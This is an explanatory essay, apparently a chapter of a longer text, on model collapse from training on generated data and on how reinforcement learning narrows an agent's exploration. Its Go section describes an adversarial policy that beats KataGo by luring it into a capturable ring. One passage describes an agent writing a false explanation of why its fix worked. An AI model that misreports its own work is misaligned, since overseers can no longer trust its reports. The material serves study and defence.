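In most of the experiments with imagined outcomes, the policy trained on a world model's output, but the world model trained on real recordings. A world model can also train on the output of an earlier one. If this happens repeatedly, each model inherits the previous model's errors and adds its own. Researchers call the result *model collapse*, although they disagree about how much the models must degrade before the term applies.

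### Two small cases

Suppose that a robot's tugs on a drawer vary in length, and that a model describes them with a Gaussian, or bell curve, of variance σ². The model generates 100 tugs. A second model fits a new curve to those 100 and generates 100 more for a third, and so on, while nobody measures another real tug. Maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, estimates the variance as

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

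where n is the number of tugs and x̄ is their average. Because x̄ comes from the same tugs, it fits them better than the true average does, so the estimate comes out at only 1 − 1/n of the true variance on average. After t rounds, the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ²

With 100 tugs per round, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of the variance remains after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, but the curve still tends to narrow. Each round now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves only 99% of the original variance. After 100 rounds, the average variance over many runs is still σ², but half of the runs have less than about 0.36σ², and a few very wide curves keep the average up. For this reason, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by the probability that a single run ends up far from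 the truth. This definition suits large models because nobody trains one hundreds of times and averages the results.

The second case concerns rare events. Suppose the drawer's handle comes off in one pull in 1,000. The chance that this never happens in 1,000 imagined pulls is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A model that copies the frequencies in its data will then assign the event a probability of zero, and no later model in the series can recover it. Even if the handle does come off once or twice, the next round starts from that frequency and may lose the event. The event is permanently lost in about 53% of runs after two rounds and 84% after ten.

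A larger dataset does much more to keep the curve from narrowing than to keep rare events from vanishing. With a million samples per round, the curve would hardly narrow in 100 rounds, but an event with a probability of one in a million would still have a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round.

Neural networks can do more than copy the frequencies in their training data. They can also give some probability to things they have not seen, as the Othello model did when a quarter of all games were missing from its data. This may restore a lost event or produce one that could never happen.

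### The founding experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) made the term "model collapse" widely known. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The next model trained on that output. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model assigns less probability to the real next token. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34.

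When later models trained only on generated text, their perplexity rose at first and then levelled off. By one later reading of the results, it settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When each round also included a random 10% of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse. The generated text became more predictable overall, but also included passages the first model would never have produced.

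Sampling error was one cause, and the method of generating text was another. The researchers used beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of drawing them at random. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods would over-represent common patterns even if the model were perfect.

### Replacing data and adding to it

In that experiment, generated text replaced most or all of the real articles. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the real data stay in the training set and generated data accumulate beside them. They analysed a series of linear models, each predicting a number from d inputs. In each round, the latest model labels T examples, with random noise of variance σ² added, and the next model fits the result. The first model trains on real data, and its expected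 squared error is

e₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

| What each new model trains on | Error after n rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The latest generated batch | n × e₁ | 100 e₁ |
| The latest generated batch, larger each round | about (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) × e₁ | about 5.2 e₁ |
| The real data and every generated batch | (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) × e₁ | 1.63 e₁ |

The last row follows from averaging. When a model fitted to n − 1 batches generates batch n, the new batch agrees with that model except for its noise. Adding the batch moves the fit by that noise divided by n, so the noise's contribution to the squared error is divided by n². Over all rounds, these 1/n² factors sum to at most π²/6, or about 1.64. If each batch instead replaces the last, every round's noise is added to the error undivided.

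Accumulating the data limits the damage, but the generated batches don't improve the model here. After 100 rounds, the model has 100 times as much data as the first model, yet its error is 63% larger. This fits the argument that imagined data add no evidence.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found similar patterns in neural networks. They trained small language models, using children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the real data. Replacing these stories with ones the models generated increased the error from round to round, while adding the generated stories to the existing ones kept the error level or reduced it. When they accumulated data for a generator of face images, the error still rose, though more slowly, and the generator apparently stopped producing details such as glasses.

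### A disagreement about what counts

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. They also analysed linear models. If a share p of n training examples is synthetic, the error when n is large compared with d is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

where c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the true one. More data reduces the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling unless p shrinks towards zero.

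If c² = σ², the formula gives a floor of 0.0001σ² with 1% synthetic data. A model trained on real data alone would need about 10,000 examples per input to do as well, so a small share of synthetic data sets a limit that few models would ever reach. With half the data synthetic, the floor is 0.25σ², which a model trained on real data alone could match with about five examples per input.

The papers make different assumptions and also use different definitions:

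| | What happens to real data | Errors in the synthetic data | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Later rounds drop most or all of it | Build up from round to round | Loss of rare events, then of variety |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | It stays, but its share shrinks | Build up, but each round counts for less | Error that grows without limit |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | It keeps a fixed share of a growing dataset | A fixed gap, however large the dataset | Error that stops falling as data grow |

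The last two results are compatible because they use different definitions of collapse. Dohmatob's error has a limit too, so it isn't collapse by Gerstgrasser's definition. Gerstgrasser's error is collapse by Dohmatob's definition, because accumulating 100 times as much data raised it to 1.63e₁, while the same amount of *real* data would have reduced it to about a hundredth of e₁.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two groups disagreed about a graph in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The group that ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. *Position* has four authors, two of whom also worked on Gerstgrasser's paper, so they are not neutral, but the point about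 definitions still holds.

The drawer example shows how much can depend on a definition. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each model divides by n − 1 when estimating the variance, the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit, even as the variance goes to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the distance grows because the curve's centre drifts at random. If each model divides by n instead, the curve narrows fast enough to shorten the later steps of this drift, and the expected squared drift never exceeds σ². With 100 tugs per round, whether the error "diverges" depends on whether each model divides by 99 or 100.

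Schaeffer and colleagues do not expect models trained on web data to become useless, because real data will remain in the training sets. In a simple mathematical model where each round copies the outcome frequencies of the previous one, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models on web-scale data before only one outcome was left. They do expect models to lose rare data, though they can't say how much or how quickly.

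### Fresh data and stable sources

More recent work considers loops that also receive new real data. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analysed the type of model behind most image generators. If a share α of each round's data is new and real, the influence of an error made m rounds ago shrinks by a factor of

(1 − α)²ᵐ

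With 10% new data, an error from ten rounds ago keeps about 12% of its original influence. With 50%, an error from three rounds ago keeps less than 2%. This result holds when each round's error is small. New data make old errors fade but don't stop new ones, so a model that keeps making errors of the same size never reaches the true distribution. In a simulation with 10% new data, the generated points spread out over 20 rounds, so collapse doesn't always reduce variety.

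Accumulating data gives less protection if the old data are rewritten. In Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues' experiments, each of six stages added new human text, but the latest model rewrote all the text from earlier stages. The share of unaltered human text fell from 100% to about a sixth, and the models deteriorated. Because a model tends to give high probabilities to the tokens in its own text, the researchers excluded tokens with probabilities above a threshold, such as 0.9, from the training loss. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they failed.

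In image generators, model collapse may first appear as copying of the training images. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 32,768 real photographs and replaced the training data each round with images generated by the previous model. Early models made new images, but later ones could only reproduce images from their training sets. The generated images had gathered into tight clusters, which are easy to memorise, although their overall variance had hardly changed. The researchers think variance falls too slowly to matter much in practice. They slowed the copying by choosing more varied training images.

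A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the source is stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In these networks, a model collapses if unstable data can reach it, directly or through other models, but not if all its data come from a model anchored to stable sources. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a series of learners trained on generated data could settle on a well-structured dataset, though the theory covers only a simple kind of neural network.

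Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as generally irreversible. This is true of a loop that has discarded its real data and collects no more. Otherwise, a lost event can return as soon as someone records it again.

### When a verifier chooses the data

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it, and the filter can supply information that the model lacks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that accepts examples close enough to its own predictions. At first, filtering improves the model by removing some of its random errors. But it also moves the model towards the verifier's predictions, and in the paper's linear model the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

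Suppose a tug moves the drawer 10 cm, but the model predicts 10.3 cm and the verifier is centred on 9.5 cm. If each round halves the prediction's distance from 9.5 cm, the next three predictions are 9.9, 9.7 and 9.6 cm. The error falls from 0.3 to 0.1 cm in the first round, then rises to 0.3 and 0.4 cm as it approaches 0.5 cm. A stricter verifier would bring the model to 9.5 cm sooner but wouldn't change where it ends up. The model would keep improving only if the verifier were centred on 10 cm.

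Yi and colleagues also tested this on handwritten digits. Their image generator started with 500 real images. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images picked the most realistic tenth of the generator's output, and the generator trained on those images. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. The verifier was trained on tens of thousands of images that the generator was not, and its choices passed on some of the information in them, so the result doesn't show that a generator can improve from its own output alone. Verifiers trained on fewer images brought smaller gains, and with the weakest ones the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

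*Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents. Training on cases that real outcomes have confirmed prevents ordinary collapse, but over time the model comes to reflect the verifier's mistakes. If ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verifier's judgements and the truth, and C is the largest possible reward, the cost is at most

C√(2ε)

With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, that is 0.2. The advantage is that developers can estimate a verifier's errors by testing it on difficult cases with known answers.

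### Code models that review themselves

These results suggest that an outside check should protect a model better than its own judgement. Song, Cai and Zhao tested this with four small code models in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026). In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs and then trained on 5,000 of them. With no review, it trained on whatever it had written. One outside check accepted only programs that compiled, and another rejected programs that were very short or repetitive. In self-review, the model kept the quarter of its programs it found most predictable, or the quarter it rated most clearly "good" rather than "bad".

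The table shows success on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, after five rounds. For each model, it gives the result for the better of the two outside checks and for the better of the two kinds of self-review.

| Model | Before training | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
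| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every kind of review. Self-review did best for three of the four models, and on a second benchmark, two models did best with no review. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but these scores do little to support that.

They don't refute it either, because the outside checks were weak. A program can compile and still give the wrong answer. For the Qwen model, the compile check raised the share of runnable training programs from 33.4% to 89.8%, yet the model's score still fell by almost three-quarters. Self-review was also much more selective, keeping one program in four while the compile check accepted nearly nine in ten. The study did not include the informative comparison, which would be with a filter that tests whether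 each program gives the right answers.

Song and colleagues make a stronger case in theory. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the chance that the reviewer accepts it. The training data then follow

p(c) r(c) / Σ p(c′) r(c′)

If the reviewer gives every program the model is likely to write the same score, r cancels out and the review has no effect. Something like this happened in one of their runs, where the model's ratings of its own programs rose while fewer of them were correct. A compile check can't drift this way, because its rule stays the same however the model changes.

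### From collapse to agents

Agents train on their own outputs, so these findings may apply to them. Whether their knowledge of the world decays depends on what they learn to produce and where the outcomes in their training data came from.

| Training | What the model learns to produce | Who supplied the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with real tools | Its own reasoning and commands | The environment |
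| The same, with outcome prediction | The environment's output as well | The environment |
| Practice in a simulator | Its own reasoning and commands | A world model |
| Retraining a world model on its own rollouts | Imagined outcomes | A world model |
| Retraining a language model on its own text | All of the text | Nobody, or the model itself |

The first premise is only partly true, because a rollout with real tools also contains output the model did not write. Song's models fit the last row, since their training data consisted of programs without a record of what the programs did.

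The second premise is that generated data replace real data, with no fresh supply and no good filter. An agent that keeps acting collects new real outcomes every round. Suppose the robot pulls the real drawer 1,000 times a round and keeps its records. The chance that the handle never comes off in ten rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. In the imagined series, the event had disappeared by the tenth round in 84% of runs. Even a robot that threw away its old records could observe the event again later.

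The agent's choice of actions has no such protection. If the agent rarely tries a command, that command may be missing from the next batch of rollouts, just as the handle was missing from the imagined pulls. Rewards filter the rollouts for success but not for variety.

The conclusion also assumes that a model loses knowledge about the world when its actions become less varied. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed the predictions of Shrivastava and colleagues' agents, which is evidence against this assumption, at least for training of moderate length. Practice in a simulator is riskier if the policy and the world model share a network, but in DreamGym they were separate.

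An agent that works with real tools can still pick up false beliefs from its own writing. Suppose it reinstalls a module, the tests pass, and it writes that the old version was faulty, when the actual problem was a missing file. The passing tests don't contradict this explanation, and because the run succeeded, training makes the false explanation more likely along with the useful command.

Notes that an agent saves for later can cause the same problem without any training. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) measured errors in a store that an agent writes for itself. In one setting, all but 3.6% of the 220 runs ended at one of two opposite extremes, so the average was a poor description of any particular run.

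The argument is strongest for the last two rows of the table, where the targets include outcomes that a model made up. Even there, collapse requires the loop to run for several rounds without enough real data or an adequate verifier. When an agent trains on what its tools return, the loss of rare events is more likely to start with the agent's choice of actions. If the robot learns to leave the drawer alone, its records will never show the handle coming off, even though every outcome in them is real.

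## How getting better at a task narrows what an agent sees

An agent whose records are all real can still lose touch with part of its environment, because reward changes where it goes. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a kitchen along a corridor or across a courtyard. The corridor works 80% of the time. The courtyard works 60% of the time, because its gate sometimes jams. At first the robot picks a route at random. In each round it makes 100 trips, and its policy then learns to copy the successful ones. If p is the chance that it takes the corridor, the chance in the next round is about

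p′ = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.6(1 − p))

Each round therefore multiplies the odds that the robot takes the corridor by 4/3. The robot crosses the courtyard on about 5% of its trips after 10 rounds and 0.3% after 20, when most batches of 100 trips contain no courtyard trip. The robot will make only about 267 courtyard trips however long training continues, more than 90% of them in the first ten rounds.

Now someone repairs the gate, and the courtyard route works 95% of the time. It is now the better route, but the robot's records still show a 60% success rate, and the robot doesn't discover the change because it no longer goes that way.

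This would happen even if both routes worked equally well. If the policy copied 100 successes per round, chance would gradually lead it to favor one route. The quantity p(1 − p), which is largest when the robot uses both routes equally, would shrink by an average of 1% per round, the same rate at which the bell curve in the model-collapse example lost variance.

Each courtyard record was true when the robot made it, and one more trip would add real evidence, whereas in model collapse the outcomes themselves are false and generating more of them doesn't help. But the gap in the robot's records is hard to notice, because a world model trained on its recent trips will do very well when tested on those trips. By Bateman and colleagues' bound, those same trips contain less and less information about the effects of choosing a route. An agent that is also rewarded for correct predictions may even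 seek out dull results, as happened in some ECHO runs.

### Two checkpoints of one robot policy

Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, measured what a narrower policy does to a world model. In their study the narrowing came from prolonged imitation, not from reward. They trained robot policies to copy demonstrations and saved copies, called *checkpoints*, along the way. To compare checkpoints they used *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If q is the chance that one attempt succeeds from a given starting position, then

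pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ over all starting positions

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, while pass@k for a large k shows how many starting positions the policy can handle at all. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time from each of two positions. If more training makes it perfect from one but leaves it with a 10% chance from the other, pass@1 rises from 50% to 55%, but pass@10 falls from 99.9% to 83%.

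Real policies changed in the same way. On an assembly task, training for 800 passes through the data instead of 400 raised pass@1 from 29.9% to 32.8% but lowered pass@10 from 63.9% to 59.1%. On another task, the researchers ran each checkpoint 32 times from each of 500 positions. Late in training, the number of positions from which the policy often succeeded had grown, but so had the number from which it never succeeded.

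They then built two datasets for each of two simulated tasks, threading and clearing away a mug. Both datasets contained the same 200 demonstrations. They added 1,000 rollouts from an earlier checkpoint with higher coverage to one dataset and 1,000 from the final checkpoint to the other, keeping the failures in both. They evaluated the two resulting world models with the same test, using rollouts from checkpoints throughout training. Chen and colleagues' comparison of active and passive agents had no such shared test.

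The earlier checkpoint's data gave a lower prediction error at every horizon on both tasks, but the differences were small. Two steps ahead, the errors were 0.1033 and 0.1059 for threading (a gap of about 2.5%) and 0.1275 and 0.1291 for the mug (about 1.2%). The gap was larger for a real robot pushing a T-shaped block, where 200 rollouts from the earlier checkpoint gave 6–7% lower image error than 200 from the later one. That robot's earlier checkpoint also succeeded more often, by 10 percentage points, so its rollouts differed in more than variety.

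This is probably a mild case of narrowing. Policies that Sun and colleagues retrained on the final checkpoint's successes still completed only 32% of threading attempts and 50% of mug attempts. Their behavior was much less fixed than that of the robot that always takes the corridor, and frequent failure also adds variety.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers use the same measure to ask what reinforcement learning does to a language model. They draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate

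pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model with 2 correct answers in 100 has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@50 of 75%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

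With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems the models could solve. The base model produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its good answers sooner but lose some of the rarer ones. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, let a model solve new problems.

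One likely reason is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, so training can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes.

Yue and colleagues had suggested that longer interaction with an environment might change the result. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that required searching a small collection of texts. One version learned by reinforcement learning, and another imitated expert searches on the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

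| Problems | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Gained / lost | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 / 3 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 / 1 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 / 1 | 73 |

The numbers in the last row are too small to prove Zhai and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do. A problem that the base model solves once in 100 attempts on average has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64, so the model may have missed some of the "new" problems by chance. The mathematics row gives an idea of the noise, because the imitator gained five problems there even though neither version practised mathematics. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. On the last set of questions, the reinforcement-learning agent solved nine that the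 imitator never solved, and the imitator solved one that the agent never did. Here, training on its own attempts left the agent with more options than training on experts' runs, though those runs showed only the correct path.

Another reply, *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))*, reports that language models acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. This could fit with Yue's results. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely to show up at any practical k. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will complete the whole task about 35% of the time. Reinforcement learning has then, in practice, given the model a new ability by making it more reliable at steps it could already take.

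The newer measurements mostly agree with Yue's. *Beyond Reasoning (2026)* found that reinforcement learning on factual questions made known facts easier to recall, but that the trained models' lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. In November 2026, *What Broke & Why (2026)* still called the matter a "live argument". In its own test with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall would be one problem on a 30-problem test, so it is weak evidence of lost variety.

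### What is known about the proofs of 2026

By then AI systems had solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof contains 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers.

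These systems do more than repeat what people have already written, but the pass@k dispute is about whether the same model could have found such a proof before reinforcement learning, given enough attempts. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) does not compare the model before and after reinforcement learning in this way.

The agents' own output helped them while they worked. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI gave agents working on Navier–Stokes the solution to a related problem that other agents had just found, and it passed useful ideas between groups. In these cases the agents' writing served as input, and no model had to train on it. During the effort OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model, but it did not disclose what that training involved. For a larger release in October, OpenAI's *Sharing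 AI progress in mathematics* lists summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing costs and the number of problems attempted, but no training method.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives most of the credit to *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. He describes other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that this stage produces, which he measures by log-perplexity, or how poorly the model predicts each token of unseen text on average. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the groundbreaking mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's figure has fallen about seven times faster since early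 2026 than in the years before. The base models were therefore improving quickly in the months before the proofs appeared, so reinforcement learning doesn't deserve all the credit.

Reinforcement learning probably deserves some credit for the proofs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that when the base model's perplexity stays the same, open models improve 52% as fast as the best open models do overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction of text. That includes reinforcement learning, but also longer reasoning and better fine-tuning data. The closed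 models behind the proofs may differ.

### Self-play in Go

Developers can train an agent to play the board game Go without any human data, which makes it easier to see what the agent can learn from its own experience. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version had learned partly from human games. A similar network that DeepMind trained only on human games predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse.

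In self-play, the rules of the game decide every result, so the outcomes are always correct. But because the opponent is the same network, the program practises only in positions that players like itself create.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for positions outside that range. They trained an adversary to beat one fixed opponent, KataGo, a superhuman program that had learned mainly by self-play. The adversary won more than 97% of its games, although it was not a good Go player in general. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, which KataGo did not defend in time. The strategy also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to win with it unaided.

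KataGo applies the rules perfectly, so its world model of the board is exact in the sense used here. But it misjudged which positions were winning. Narrow experience can therefore harm an agent's decisions even when the agent can predict the result of every move.

Retraining KataGo against the attack has only partly fixed the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences: training on positions constructed by hand, alternating between training new attackers and training the program against them, and changing the network's architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked were variations on the same ring.

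Changing the architecture didn't remove the weakness, so the training is the more likely cause. Tseng and colleagues name a lack of variety in training as one of two gaps to close, but they did not show that more varied self-play from the beginning would have prevented the weakness.

### Keeping the other route open

The oldest remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which pays the policy for being unpredictable. The policy maximises

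expected reward + β × H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of its choices and β sets the size of the bonus. With entropy measured using natural logarithms, the best policy chooses each option in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is the option's average reward. For the delivery robot, β = 0.1 keeps the courtyard at 12% of trips and lowers the overall success rate from 80% to 77.6%. That is enough to discover the repaired gate.

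The bonus also rewards useless variety. If the robot also had 1,000 pointless movements that never reached the kitchen, the same bonus would make it choose one of them on 23% of its trips. A language model chooses from many thousands of tokens at every step, most of them nonsense, so a bonus large enough to preserve rare good ideas can also produce gibberish. Curiosity rewards and the AIM algorithm avoid some of this waste by giving a bonus only for actions likely to teach the model something.

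Training against varied opponents has a similar effect in games. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, trained against frozen copies of its earlier selves and opponents designed to exploit its weaknesses. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server. The results in Go show the limit of this approach, since a program that has learned to resist every attacker it has faced can still lose to a new one.

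Keeping old data prevents forgetting but doesn't bring the data up to date. Even if the delivery robot stored the data from all its courtyard trips, its world model would still predict that the gate jams.

For robot policies, choosing a different checkpoint takes no extra work. Sun and colleagues retrained policies on the successful rollouts of each checkpoint. In the threading task, training on the earlier checkpoint's successes gave a pass@1 of 37% and a pass@32 of 89%, compared with 32% and 81% for the final checkpoint's. They also tried to prevent the narrowing, but networks from 24 million to 1 billion parameters all lost coverage late in training, and a slower learning rate only postponed the loss. A method called JointAug kept pass@10 from falling across five simulated tasks, with pass@1 as high as before or higher. It uses a second network to generate new pairs of camera images and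 actions, which make up half of the policy's training data. These pairs contain no outcomes and add no evidence about the world, but they seem to help by making it harder for the policy to memorise its 200 demonstrations.

Information from outside can widen a policy's range as well as preserve it, as Yue and colleagues found with a stronger model's answers. Outside documents can similarly broaden a model's predictions, as web search results did for Prime Intellect's agent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning itself can take a model's reasoning beyond the base model's if the training problems follow a planned sequence, or curriculum.

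The delivery robot needs much less than this. If it reserved 2 of every 100 trips for the courtyard, it would lose 0.4 deliveries per 100 trips while the gate was faulty. Once the gate was repaired, the robot would make 20 courtyard trips in ten rounds of 100. About 19 would succeed, while its old records would lead it to expect 12.
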